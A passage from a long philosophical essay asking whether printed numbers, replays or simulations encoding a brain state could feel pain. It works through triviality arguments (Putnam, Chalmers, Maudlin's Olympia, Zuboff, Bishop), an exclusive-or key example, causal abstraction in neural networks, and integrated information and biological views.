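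Chalmers answers that we choose how to describe an object, but not whether the description fits. In the same way, we can measure a table in inches or centimetres, but we can't decide how long it is. Every object implements some trivial computation, such as one with a single state, and most objects implement several. This is a problem only if every object implements every computation, so Chalmers's answer depends on whether a good definition of implementation can rule that out for the rock and the wall.

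### A key for every number

The freedom to choose a code is even easier to see with a written number. The operation *exclusive-or* compares two rows of binary digits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the page | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Key | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that 1011 were the state of a very small mind in pain. Under the key 1101, the page with 0110 on it records that state. Under the key 0110, the same page gives 0000, and under 0111 it gives 0001. Each of the sixteen possible keys gives a different one of the sixteen possible results. The key for a particular target is the exclusive-or of the number and the target. This works for rows of any length, so for any 10¹⁵-bit number and any brain state of the same length, exactly one key turns the number into the brain state.

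Someone who has only the number therefore knows nothing about the mind. Whoever made the key chose it to fit, so the information about the mind came from the key. But exclusive-or is symmetrical, so a page with 1101 on it gives the same result under the key 0110. Someone who found both sheets couldn't tell from the sheets alone which was the number and which was the key. This helps explain why the last of the John Smith scenarios, the replay encrypted with a one-time pad, looks so much like writing random digits.

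A short key can't supply a mind in this way. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so under a fixed decryption method a file can decrypt to at most that many results. That is a vanishingly small share of the 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ possible rows of digits as long as a brain state. If one of the keys produces a detailed human brain, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and nearly all of the brain's description must have been in the file. John's description therefore stays on the disk when a short key is lost, although it becomes hard to find, whereas losing a one-time pad removes it.

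Banning codes wouldn't solve the problem either, because computers compress, encrypt and rearrange their data all the time. Even the definition of an emulation allows a one-to-one relabelling of states. If we read the cells of the toy machine from right to left, its history changes from 5, 3, 6 to 5, 6, 3, and a machine that rotates left becomes one that rotates right. Both descriptions seem fair, so we need a reason to accept this sort of code and reject a key that supplies a new digit for every digit of the brain.

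### A clock with a dial

Chalmers's reason is that an implementation needs more than the right states in the right order. Whenever the system is in the state that counts as A, it must go to one that counts as B, however it got into A. The rock doesn't meet this requirement. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock would have been cooler, and Putnam's definitions don't specify what that cooler condition would have counted as. Putnam did argue that each state of the rock determines the next, but only given everything that would act on it during the next minute, and Chalmers regards this as cheating.

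The rule must also hold for states that never came up. "Rotate left" applies to eight states, and the rock supplies only three of them. Chalmers says Putnam has found only a *trace*, the sequence of states from a single run.

He then shows that a very simple object can meet both demands. It needs a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it. It also needs a dial, which is any part that stays in whatever position someone leaves it. For the toy machine, the dial needs only four positions, because the machine's eight states form four separate loops.

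| Position of the dial | What successive ticks of the clock count as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 6, 5, 3, 6 ... |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4 ... |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 ... |
| 4 | 7, 7, 7 ... |

With the dial at 1, the clock's ticks count as 5, 3, 6 and so on. With the dial at 2, they would have counted as 1, 2, 4. Whichever of the eight states the clock and dial were in, they would go on to the correct next one. A kitchen clock with an unconnected four-position dial therefore runs "rotate left", including everything the machine would have done from other starting points.

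According to Chalmers, a system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input, provided that the clock never repeats a state and the dial has enough positions. An unused 125-terabyte disk could serve as the dial for a simulated brain whose state takes up 10¹⁵ bits. So if we put such a clock next to the disk, the two together would implement any simulated brain of that size that ran without input, even if we never read the disk.

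Chalmers takes this to show that such automata are the wrong kind of machine for describing a mind, because from any starting state they can follow only one sequence of states. Adding input allows different sequences, but that isn't enough either. A system with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs still implements every automaton that would respond as it does. On this account, two people who behaved the same way would have the same mind, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

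These automata still treat each total state as a single unit. Chalmers therefore proposes the *combinatorial state automaton*, whose states have several parts, with a rule for how each part's next value depends on the present values of the parts. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the rule requires. The three-cell machine does this. Flipping only its middle cell changes what the left cell will be one tick later. You can't do the same with the clock and dial, because no region of them is the middle cell. We could call the middle cell "on" whenever the clock and dial together are in certain states, but we would have to define the other two cells over the same clock and dial, so the cells wouldn't have separate regions.

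One kind of false implementation still satisfies the definition. It requires every part of the system to keep a complete record of all the parts at every earlier step. A system of three parts would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. A version with as many parts as a brain would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second of simulated life. Chalmers thinks a good definition should exclude even this, but doesn't know exactly how. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers move a value from one place in memory to another while a program runs.

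A printed number is a much easier case than any of these, because ink doesn't change from one state to another under any code. Calculating by hand is different. Chalmers argues that the marks on paper in Searle's Chinese room affect one another through the man who follows the rules, so they could support a mind distinct from his.

However, only people who think that the states must produce one another can give this reply. Denicola dropped that requirement when he replaced the simulation with a disk, and when he moved to paper he also dropped the requirement that anything happen. All he has left is a correspondence between digits and brain states, and any row of digits corresponds to any brain state of the same length under some code. Anyone who thinks that a stack of paper can be conscious has to explain why the ordinary code counts and the others don't.

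People can also resist Chalmers from the opposite direction. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues only that every open physical system implements the trace of a program's run over a limited period. That would revive the problem if experience depends only on what actually happens, not on what the rock would have done under a cloud.

### When the decoder does all the work

The computer scientist Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, tests such claims by asking whether the object would be useful as a computer. Suppose somebody claims that a waterfall plays chess. The laws of physics determine the water's final state from its starting state, and with the right labels we can read each starting state as a chess position and the resulting final state as a good move. To use the waterfall, we would have to translate a position into a starting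 state, let the water fall, and translate the final state into a move.

Aaronson expects that the translation would involve working out the move. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, another program plays equally well without it, using similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, whoever is looking at it.

Computer scientists face a similar difficulty when they compare two problems by asking whether a method for solving one could be used to solve the other. If the translation between the problems is allowed enough computing power to solve the second one by itself, the method is unnecessary and the comparison is meaningless. They therefore allow only translations that are too weak to do this. Aaronson recommends the same precaution to anyone who claims that a waterfall and a chess program carry out equivalent computations.

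The exclusive-or key fails the test if we count the work of making the key as well as the work of using it. If we counted only the work of using it, the key would pass, because comparing digits is about as simple as computation gets. But to make the key 1101 you need both 0110 and 1011, so you must already have the mind state. To make keys for ten minutes of experience, somebody would have to get the whole history from somewhere, normally by running the simulation, and the page of random digits would save them no work. An ordinary saved file does let its owner skip the simulation, so the test gives the right answer for both the key and the file when we count all the work.

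The conjecture is unproven, and it assumes a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states. Aaronson accepts this, and points out that every computational problem depends on a similar assumption. For example, if people wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, factoring them would take no effort.

The test is also hard to apply to a single number, because complexity theory is mostly about how the work grows as problems get larger, and a single number has a fixed size. A decoder could have one particular brain state built into it and print that state whatever page you fed it. It would be very fast, but it would have to contain all 10¹⁵ bits of the state. For a single number, the decoder's length is therefore a better sign than its running time that the brain state comes from the decoder rather than the page. Some writers would give a mind less weight the longer the decoder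 needed to find it.

Even when we can apply the test, it measures how useful an object is to someone outside it, and a pain doesn't have to be useful to anyone. A saved recording of torture passes easily, although many computationalists think the recording feels nothing. Someone who agrees with Putnam could also insist that the waterfall suffers under a code nobody could ever use. This is consistent, but it gives us no reason to pity the waterfall, because under another unusable code it feels pleasure.

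### A mind spread over two sheets

Another suggestion is that the mind belongs to the number and the code together, so the pair of 0110 and 1101 would contain a mind even though neither does alone. Chalmers makes a similar-sounding proposal. Because one computer could run two programs, each sufficient for a mind, he would attribute each mind to the computer paired with a particular automaton. In his pairs, however, the computer must already have the right causal structure. Naming the automaton only specifies which structure we mean, whereas an exclusive-or key supplies everything the page lacks.

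The suggestion respects the symmetry between the two sheets, since destroying either one destroys the information. But it isn't clear when a number and a key count as a pair. If the key only has to exist as a mathematical object, every page has every key, so every page again contains every mind. If somebody has to write the key down, two sheets of apparently random digits could jointly contain a person in pain while one sheet is in Canada and the other is in Peru. Burning the sheet in Canada would end the pain without changing anything on the sheet in Peru. We could require the sheets to be close together, but computationalism doesn't explain why distance should matter.

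The key also needs a code of its own. Someone who writes 1 where the digits agree, rather than where they differ, will combine 0110 and 1101 into 0100 instead of 1011. We could put the correct rule on a third sheet, but then we would need a way to read that sheet. The problem goes away if a person or machine combines the first two sheets and writes down the result. But then 1011 is written on an ordinary sheet, and we can ask directly whether writing down a mind state is enough to create an experience.

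### Hitting a mind by accident

If we settle on one code in advance, very few numbers describe minds. A random n-bit number has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of matching a given n-bit state, because each bit has one chance in two of being right. For a four-bit state, the probability is one in sixteen. For a brain state of 10¹⁵ bits, it is about one in 10 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁴. Writing out the zeros in that last number would fill about 10¹¹ pages, as many as the brain state itself would fill.

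This doesn't conflict with the claim that every number contains every mind, because there we can choose the code after seeing the number. If we can choose any code, the probability of a match is 1.

The estimate assumes a single target, but many different brain states would presumably be painful. Even if only a tenth of the bits mattered and the rest could have any value, the probability would be about one in 10 to the power of 3 × 10¹³. Generating 10⁵⁰ random numbers of the right length would reduce that exponent of 30 trillion by only 50. Combining sheets with exclusive-or wouldn't raise the probability much either, because a hundred random sheets have only about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

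Shorter numbers would be much easier to produce by chance. The CerebroSim model regenerates its connections from a seed, and a code could in principle regenerate everything in a simulated brain this way. If a 40-bit seed were enough, a random number would match a given seed about once in a trillion attempts. But such a code could describe only about a trillion brains, and it would have to include the whole program for producing them, which somebody would have to write first.

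Nobody has proved the common claim that the binary digits of π contain every finite block of digits, which would include every state number. This would follow if π were *normal* in base two, meaning that every block of n binary digits turned up with a long-run frequency of 2⁻ⁿ. Mathematicians generally expect π to be normal, but that is also unproven.

If π is normal, any given block of n bits appears in it infinitely often, but we should expect to search about 2ⁿ binary digits before finding it. Three seconds of a simulated brain, at a thousand states per second, come to 3 × 10¹⁸ bits, so no computer will find them by chance. Telling somebody where to look wouldn't help either, because the position would usually be a number about as long as the record. In effect the position is another key, and you would have to know the record already to find it.

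Counting up from zero would reach every number eventually, given enough time and paper, without relying on an unproved conjecture. If writing a state number were enough to cause an experience, a long enough count would cause every experience that state numbers can describe, in numerical order. But a person counting to a thousand has no reason to worry, and neither does someone printing random digits under a code chosen in advance, because neither is likely to produce a number that describes an experience. Someone who prints a saved brain state can't rely on those odds, because she already has the right number.

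### Neural networks that fit any algorithm

The same freedom to choose a code has caused trouble in research on artificial neural networks. One method for finding out which algorithm a network uses to solve a problem, called *causal abstraction*, starts with a guess at the algorithm and a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's intermediate steps. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its activity with what another input would have produced, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This test is much stricter than Putnam's, because the match must also hold when researchers interfere with the network.

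Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes worthless if researchers can use any map they like, because for every algorithm that solves the problem, there is some map under which the network passes all of these tests. The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, that the network already gives the right answers, and that different inputs produce different activity in every layer. It also assumes that suitable activity in any layer could produce any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

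Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice. In one experiment, language models had to add the recipient's name to the end of a sentence about one person giving something to another. Only the larger models learned to do this. With a flexible enough map, however, the researchers could match a simple algorithm for the task to models of every size. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. When the researchers allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the space of a network's activity but not bend it, they came close to a perfect match only with a fully trained model.

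The flexible maps seem to have supplied much of the result themselves, like an exclusive-or key. But in another experiment, accuracy for one algorithm stayed around 50% whatever map the researchers used, possibly because even the flexible map wasn't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones.

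Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. It is stronger in one respect, because the false implementations pass tests that the rock would fail. But it assumes a network that already gives the right answers, so it doesn't apply to rocks. That makes it closer to Putnam's claim that anything with the right responses implements every automaton with those responses.

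Chalmers's demand for separate regions would exclude maps that mix the activity of many neurons, but trained networks do spread information across many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. Researchers couldn't find the expected algorithm by assigning groups of neurons to its steps, but they found it after a simple rotation of the network's activity. A strict demand for separate regions would therefore exclude a network that apparently does implement the algorithm.

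Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the loose definition of implementation, but they don't think that every true claim of implementation explains much. If we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system, they find it hard to see what more than a true claim of implementation we could need. Usually, though, a good explanation should also help us predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can judge pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares the relations within the pairs. If we are right, she should also be able to judge pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A map tailored to the examples we have already seen doesn't give us such a prediction.

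This is a sensible standard for explaining behaviour, but Geiger and colleagues say that a good explanation depends on the goals and interests of the people who want it. Whether a rock is in pain presumably doesn't depend on what anyone wants explained. To use the standard for experiences, a computationalist would have to show that the better map corresponds to something in the object itself.

Checking whether a code still works as the record continues can at least separate ordinary codes from keys made to fit one record. The code for the three-cell machine decodes the record as 5, 3, 6, and if the record continues, it decodes the next entry as 5, as the machine's rule predicts. The key 1101 covers only the four digits of 0110. Each further digit of the record needs a new key digit, which only someone who already knows what the mind does next can supply. If the page records a single brain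 state, there is no next entry to check, so only the lengths of the codes can be compared.

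## Does experience depend on the physical process or only on the form of the computation?

Suppose everyone has agreed on a code under which a stack of pages correctly records ten minutes of a brain in pain. We still don't know whether a correct record is enough for pain. On the *formal-content view*, the form of a computation alone determines whether there is an experience, so there is pain wherever the same pattern of states occurs. On the *physical-realisation view*, an experience also requires the right kind of physical process.

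If experience depends only on the form of the computation, printed pages that contain the whole pattern carry the pain. They don't if experience requires the right kind of physical process, because the ink doesn't do anything. But "the right kind of process" could mean several things. It might be enough for the right events to happen in the right order. Perhaps the events also have to cause one another, or the system has to be able to respond to events that never happen, or everything has to take place in living tissue. Any of these requirements would exclude a printed page, but they have different implications for replays and computers. Each also needs some support besides the fact that it excludes the page.

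Computationalists can hold either that experience depends on the physical process or that it depends only on the form of the computation. They think that a brain and a computer could have the same computational structure, but they need not think that a description of that structure has it too.

### Caring about algorithms rather than materials

In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that a mind's moral weight depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it is made of. He proposes that two versions of your brain would deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. You couldn't tell whether your neurons were carbon or silicon, how thick the wires were, or where your memories were stored. Tomasik says the memories could even be scribbles on paper, if the rest of the brain could access them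 fast enough.

He finds it harder to accept a program that lists the position of every proton, neutron and electron in your body and keeps updating the list, because it looks like arithmetic rather than thinking. But real physics also consists of particles moving, none of which thinks, and a mind appears only at a larger scale. So he is inclined to accept the program as well.

A giant lookup table would also output the claim that it couldn't tell itself apart from you. Tomasik points out that he could paint the same claim on a rock. He thinks the table probably isn't conscious, because it finds the answers without going through the steps: "What matters is the journey, not the destination." In 2016 he added that his test was slightly inadequate, partly because it assumes we already know which computations count as you.

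Tomasik treats written numbers much as he treats the table. Plato could imagine a computation without performing it, and a static representation doesn't perform one either. Even if somebody wrote out a googolplex digits of π, the brains encoded in them wouldn't be moving in time, and he isn't sure how much a snapshot of a brain matters. So someone can think that what a computation is made of hardly matters and still not treat written digits as equivalent to a running program.

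Tomasik thinks "suffering" is a loose category like "table", and we have to decide what to include in it. He doesn't think there is a hidden fact about whether the ink suffers. He would give less weight to more complicated interpretations of a physical process. For example, he would give hardly any weight to the strained interpretation that a video-game character who runs away from bullets enjoys being shot and wants to save each bullet for later.

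He also uses this weighting to deal with *counterfactual robustness*. A system is robust in this sense if it would also have responded correctly to inputs or states that did not occur. In his example, a cloud of dust happens to blow about for a second in the pattern of a conscious brain's firing, but a slightly different breeze would have broken the pattern. Chalmers and others require robustness, usually to avoid finding minds in random events. Tomasik thinks a penalty for complicated interpretations can serve the same purpose, although he allows that robustness might affect how natural an interpretation is. He would care about Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from randomly moving particles, and is glad that they are probably very rare.

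This makes it hard for him to dismiss replays. If dust can count because it makes the right moves, a computer that loads saved states in the right order apparently can too, and its states are much easier to interpret than the dust's.

### Being ready for what never happens

Requiring counterfactual robustness excludes replays, because a replay loads the next number in the file even if someone changes the cells. It also excludes printed numbers, which don't respond to anything, and Putnam's rock, which follows the right sequence only on the one occasion he describes.

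A toy that says "nine" when you ask it for three times three isn't a calculator unless it would also have answered other questions correctly. That requirement seems reasonable for computation, but it isn't obvious that pain has a similar one. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, take the central difficulty from the philosopher Colin Klein: whether a system computes depends on what could have happened, whereas an experience presumably depends only on what does happen. Klein's example of anaesthetics supports this. They presumably work by stopping mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not by changing neurons that would have stayed silent anyway.

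The requirement also makes a person's experience depend on her surroundings. A commenter in one forum discussion imagines predicting exactly what somebody will do, then hiding cameras around her and a bomb that will go off if she departs from the prediction. She never does, so the bomb never goes off. Nobody has touched her brain, but she could have done almost nothing else and survived. We could reply that only the brain's own dispositions count, not what the bomb would do to them. But then we need a way to separate a system from its surroundings, which isn't easy when the system is a pile of paper and a person with a pencil.

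### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, uses this difficulty to argue that computationalism is false. He asks how little a machine could do and still be conscious, according to computationalists. He doesn't rely on how silly it sounds for water pipes or beer cans to have a toothache, since he finds it just as mysterious that neurons can.

Maudlin thinks three claims can't all be true. The first is that running some program on some data is enough for a certain experience, such as a toothache. The second is that nothing has the toothache unless it carries out a nontrivial computation. Computationalists need both. The third, which he calls the supervenience thesis, is that an experience depends only on the physical activity going on at the time. If so, adding or removing an object that does nothing and affects nothing can't make a difference to the experience.

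He starts with a machine called Klara that runs the toothache program. Klara could be made of anything, but he imagines it as clockwork, possibly as large as the solar system. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. At each step Klara checks a trough, then fills it, empties it or leaves it alone. It then changes its internal state and moves to another trough.

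Maudlin rearranges the troughs into the order Klara will visit them. If Klara will visit one twice, he puts another trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so they always hold the same value. Klara can now complete the whole toothache computation by moving along the row from left to right.

A much simpler machine, Olympia, can therefore make the same changes. At first, Olympia is just an arm with a hose that travels along the row, filling some troughs and knocking the plugs out of others. When the troughs hold the toothache data, the arm puts the water exactly where Klara would. But the arm would do the same with any data, so computationalists can say that Olympia isn't carrying out an interesting computation and has no toothache.

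Maudlin then adds the missing responses. Every trough gets a float and its own complete copy of Klara. A block of wood between the gears holds each copy in the state Klara would be in at that point, and a chain connects the block to the float. If the arm reaches a trough with the wrong amount of water, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. The arm then stops, and that copy takes over. One more copy stands at the end of the row. Olympia would now do whatever Klara would have done with any data, so by the computationalist's standard it is running the toothache program.

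With the toothache data, however, no float moves. The arm travels along the row as before, while every copy of Klara stands still, its gears not touching. Computationalists have to say that Olympia has a toothache while the copies are connected, and that disconnecting them by cutting a slack chain would end the toothache, although the same things happen in both cases.

A programmer could build something similar without water. Before loading each saved state, a replay program could check that the memory still held the previous one, and switch to the original simulation if it didn't. If nothing went wrong, the simulation would never run. But if robustness is required for pain, deleting the unused simulation would end the pain, even if the replay program kept making the same checks.

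Computationalists could say that cutting the chain changes Olympia's activity because it changes what would have happened in other circumstances. Maudlin compares this with a pinball machine in which a ball released in the same way always takes the same path. Removing a pin that the ball never touches changes where other balls would have gone, but it is hard to believe that it changes what this ball is doing.

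### Silent neurons and tortured walls

One forum user raises the same problem about brains. During a few minutes of torture, some of the victim's neurons may never fire, and the others may behave just as they would without them. If the inactive neurons disappeared for those minutes, the victim would still scream and beg, and the same neurons would be making her do it. But if pain requires counterfactual robustness, she might feel nothing. The user finds that unbelievable and rejects the requirement.

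A commenter answered that not firing is also something a neuron does. The user replied that empty space would have served just as well. The commenter then asked whether a person would still be conscious if their neurons existed only while affecting the next ones. The user thought so, as long as the signals got through.

Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* takes the removal much further. He imagines a robot whose program supposedly makes it conscious, and he fixes in advance everything that will happen to it during some period. The program is full of instructions like "if the light is red, stop; otherwise, go", but the light is always red during this period. An engineer can therefore delete the unused alternatives one by one without changing anything the robot does, until only a fixed sequence of states is left. Either the experience disappears along the way because the engineer deleted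 something that was never going to run, or a fixed sequence is enough for experience, and Putnam's method finds such sequences everywhere. Bishop concludes that computationalism is false.

This argument parallels the one about the surgeon who replaces neurons with chips, where it also seemed arbitrary to say that the pain stopped at any particular replacement. But the engineer's deletions aren't all alike. After losing "otherwise, go", the robot still checks the light and stops because it is red. Deleting the check as well would remove a step the robot was actually carrying out, and the robot would then stop whatever colour the light was. A computationalist can say that deleting unused alternatives doesn't affect the experience, but deleting the checks removes it.

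The forum user worried that if robustness doesn't matter and only the actual events do, the pattern of events in a brain might also occur in something that isn't a brain. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each firing fewer than a thousand times a second, so a second of experience involves at most 10¹⁴ firings. A litre of water contains at least 10²⁵ atoms, or 100 billion for every firing, and they constantly push one another about. Some selection of the particles in a wall might interact in the same pattern as the neurons in a tortured brain. The user still leaned, without enthusiasm, towards accepting that a wall could contain a tortured mind, and concluded that every theory of consciousness has absurd consequences.

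Counting atoms makes the match look easier to find than it is, because everything around the particles also pushes them, and a selection that leaves out those pushes doesn't describe what moved the particles. Another commenter suggested that we introduce the tortured person ourselves, because picking out the right particles in the right order takes a very long set of instructions, and the pattern may exist only in those instructions. The exclusive-or key raises the same problem with digits instead of particles. This argument excludes the wall but still counts a replay on a computer, because nobody needs long instructions to find the brain states there.

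### One neuron for everybody

Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) is about people who care only whether the right neurons fire. A young man's body is rotting, so his scientist friends keep his brain in a bath and make it fire as it would during pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain in half. The scientists consider joining the halves with wires, but the signals would arrive slightly late. Instead they give each half a device that plays it the impulses it would have received from the other. The halves no longer affect each other, so the scientists can keep them in different laboratories. Later they see no reason to stimulate both halves on the same day.

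A colleague called Cassander objects throughout that the halves may have to be close together, or to cause each other's activity, for there to be an experience. The others always answer that this would make no difference to the neurons.

A thousand years later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant, and billions of people are taking part. An attendant called Spoilar offers to let his neuron stand in for another man's of the same type. It then occurs to him that one neuron of each type, firing once, could stand in for every firing in every experience. Neurons of all these types are already firing in the attendants' heads, so every possible experience would already be happening and the project would be pointless. The scientists' theory is also self-defeating, because they believe in brains on the basis of their experiences, and on that theory they could have had those experiences with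 almost no brain at all.

The same reasoning takes fewer steps with written numbers. If the digits don't have to be together, in order or connected in any way, a single printed 0 and a single printed 1 already provide the digits for every state number in binary. Almost nobody would accept that a page with "01" on it contains all possible pain, so Cassander must have been right about something. Whether the two halves of a brain affect each other seems more important than how close they are, because halves joined by a fast enough link would still respond to each other from opposite sides of town. Insisting on real neurons wouldn't have helped him, because the scientists use real neurons throughout.

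### Causes without the backup

Olympia is no longer a problem if the states of a mind have to cause one another. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that Olympia doesn't compute, because the input to a computation has to be an active cause of what the machine does. The water in the troughs doesn't make the arm move or pour, even when the copies of Klara are connected. On this view, Olympia has no toothache in either case, so there is no contradiction. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also thinks computationalism survives, and says that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm, which covers every possible input, and an actual computation, which deals with only one.

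*Dispositional Implementation Solves the Superfluous Structure Problem* (Klein, 2008) gives an account of implementation along these lines. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water because of its own properties, whatever else is nearby. On Klein's account, a system computes by exercising dispositions like this one, so that its parts change as the program requires because of their own properties. The system doesn't need extra parts for inputs that never come, so it can run a program on some inputs and not on others. The torture victim's brain therefore still carries out the same computation when the silent neurons are missing. Olympia's arm only exercises a disposition to travel and pour, so Olympia doesn't run the toothache program, however many idle copies of Klara are attached.

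This excludes replays and printed pages without requiring a system to be able to respond to events that never happen. It still allows that a person could cause pain by working out each state from the previous one with a pencil.

However, causation is hard to define without mentioning things that didn't happen. We usually decide whether one event caused another by asking whether the second would have happened without the first. The idle clamp that Gidon and his colleagues simulated shows why this test isn't enough. If one neuron had failed to fire, the clamp would have made the next one fire anyway, so by this test the first neuron wasn't a cause. Yet the current that reached the second neuron came from the first, not from the clamp. A defender of the causal view has to care about where the current came from, and philosophers don't agree on a general account of causation that gets such cases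 right.

It is also unclear whether inactivity can be a cause. When the three-cell machine goes from 101 to 011, its left cell switches off because the middle cell was off. If an "off" can't be a cause, that part of the step doesn't count as causation, although it would have counted if the builder had used "off" for 1. Campero and colleagues point out that in a neural network, a zero carries information and so does an artificial neuron that doesn't fire. But a forum commenter noticed that if every empty cell in a grid can be a cause, a completely empty grid is full of causes. And anyone who thinks, as Greg Egan does, that causation is only correlation can't use it to argue that a computation on paper lacks experience.

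### Asking for more than causes

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma try to specify exactly what a simulation must share with a brain. They require the states we assign to a system to be real differences inside it that affect how it responds to interference. Two systems have the same organisation only if they respond in corresponding ways to every relevant interference, including interference with their internal parts.

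Their example is a system with two cells, x and y, and an input u, each of which is 0 or 1. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the exclusive-or of the old x and the input. An observer sees only x. If x starts at 1, y starts at 0 and the inputs are 0, 1, 0, the observer sees 1, 0, 1, 1. If y had started at 1 instead, the observer would have seen 1, 1, 1, 0.

A recording shows 1, 0, 1, 1 whatever anybody does. A table that lists the right output for every possible series of inputs responds to inputs, but it contains no variable y that anyone could set. Kanai and Ma therefore exclude both, along with static descriptions.

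Kanai and Ma also distinguish the original system from a circuit with a separate x and a separate y for every moment. Signals in this circuit travel only forward, from one moment's parts to the next moment's. To hold y at 1 for a whole run, you would have to interfere with only one part of the original system, but with a different part of the circuit for every moment. Kanai and Ma say that the two have different internal structures, but leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness.

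This difference could matter a great deal to somebody computing a mind by hand. Her pages resemble the forward-only circuit if she writes each state on a fresh sheet, but they are closer to the original system if she erases the old numbers and writes the new ones in the same places. It would be strange if she could avoid hurting anyone just by using fresh sheets.

Kanai and Ma reply to Maudlin by requiring that the parts which would have produced other responses also be active during the actual run. They describe the arm of Olympia, Maudlin's machine, as idle, but the arm moves and the copies of Klara are idle. The requirement still excludes the copies, so the reply works with this correction. But silent neurons are idle too, and they affect how a brain would respond to some interference. If they don't count as part of the brain's organisation, that organisation involves fewer possible responses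 than the definition suggests. If they do count, removing them could end a pain without changing anything that happens, which was Maudlin's complaint.

Kanai and Ma's main conclusion is that if experience depends on the organisation they describe, any system with that organisation has the same experience, even if people call it a simulation. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They don't claim that experience does depend on this organisation, or that present computers have it.

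*Integrated information theory* ties consciousness to a different kind of structure, namely how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole. Its supporters reach this conclusion from features they think every experience has. They measure the strength of these effects with a number called Φ (phi). Campero and colleagues reproduce an example of three circuits with three parts each. All three count eight pulses and then give a signal, and they go through the same overall sequence of states. Because their wiring differs, the first has a high Φ, the second has a lower one, and the third splits into two smaller systems and has a Φ of zero as a whole.

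A printed page has no parts that affect one another in this way, so under the theory it has no experience. Supporters usually say much the same about brain simulations on ordinary computers, because the simulated neurons affect one another only through components such as the processor. This keeps Φ low however faithfully the program copies a brain. Kanai and Ma object that treating the hardware components as the relevant parts is itself a choice made from outside the system. A simulation might have the right structure at a larger scale, but under the theory consciousness can exist only at the one scale where integration is greatest.

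The theory doesn't share Maudlin's starting point, because it counts inactive parts, which help determine what the whole system can do. Removing silent neurons could therefore change an experience. Supporters of the theory accept something close to what the forum user found unbelievable, but they are consistent, since they never said that an experience depends only on which neurons fire.

Biological views hold that the paper can't have experiences because it isn't alive. Searle thought the mind's ability to be about things probably depends on biochemistry, as photosynthesis and lactation do. Even a perfectly accurate simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied that Searle's view was chauvinism, based on intuitions about what a creature is made of.

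The Chinese room gives little support to the biological view. Maudlin points out that if a man worked through a toothache program by hand, nobody would expect his tooth to hurt. Any pain would belong to somebody else, and the same might be true of any understanding of Chinese.

More recent biological arguments suggest that the material might matter. Campero and colleagues describe the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that consciousness may depend on the way living bodies regulate themselves. He thinks this regulation happens at every level of a body, so there is no separate program to copy. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that a neuron's function depends so closely on its chemistry that the surgeon's chips couldn't replace it. The chips would need to respond to many different chemicals, in ways that depended on their history, and keep rebuilding their own connections. If she is right, one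 of the main arguments for computationalism describes an operation that nobody could perform. Kanai and Ma would still ask what the living material contributes to consciousness. If something nonliving could make the same contribution, consciousness wouldn't require life.

Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections of this kind by how much they rule out. Some, such as the counterfactual problem, count only against computationalism. Others, such as biological complexity, imply that consciousness in digital computers is unlikely, and others, such as integrated information theory, imply that it is impossible. Campero and colleagues warn against treating a long list of objections as evidence in itself, and they disagree with one another about how good the arguments are.

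Someone who gives up computationalism because of Olympia could still think that some physical feature of how a computer works allows it to suffer. But they would have much less reason to worry about numbers on paper, because that worry came from the idea that the right computation is enough for suffering wherever it appears.

The table shows whether an experience would accompany each act under each view, assuming the replay runs on an ordinary computer. Only the formal-content view implies that an experience would accompany printing.

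| What an experience requires | Running the simulation | Replaying the saved states | Printing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right form (formal-content view) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The right events in the right order | Yes | Yes | No |
| States that cause one another | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactual robustness | Yes | Only if a real simulation is ready to take over | No |
| The organisation Kanai and Ma describe | Only if the computer has it | No | No |
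| Integrated information | Little or none on an ordinary computer | Little or none | No |
| Living tissue | No | No | No |

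## If the number exists anyway, can writing it down matter?

If Denicola is right that a state number is enough for an experience without any ink, printing it changes nothing. The argument has four steps:

1. Numbers exist whether or not anyone writes them down, and so do the rules for getting from one to the next.
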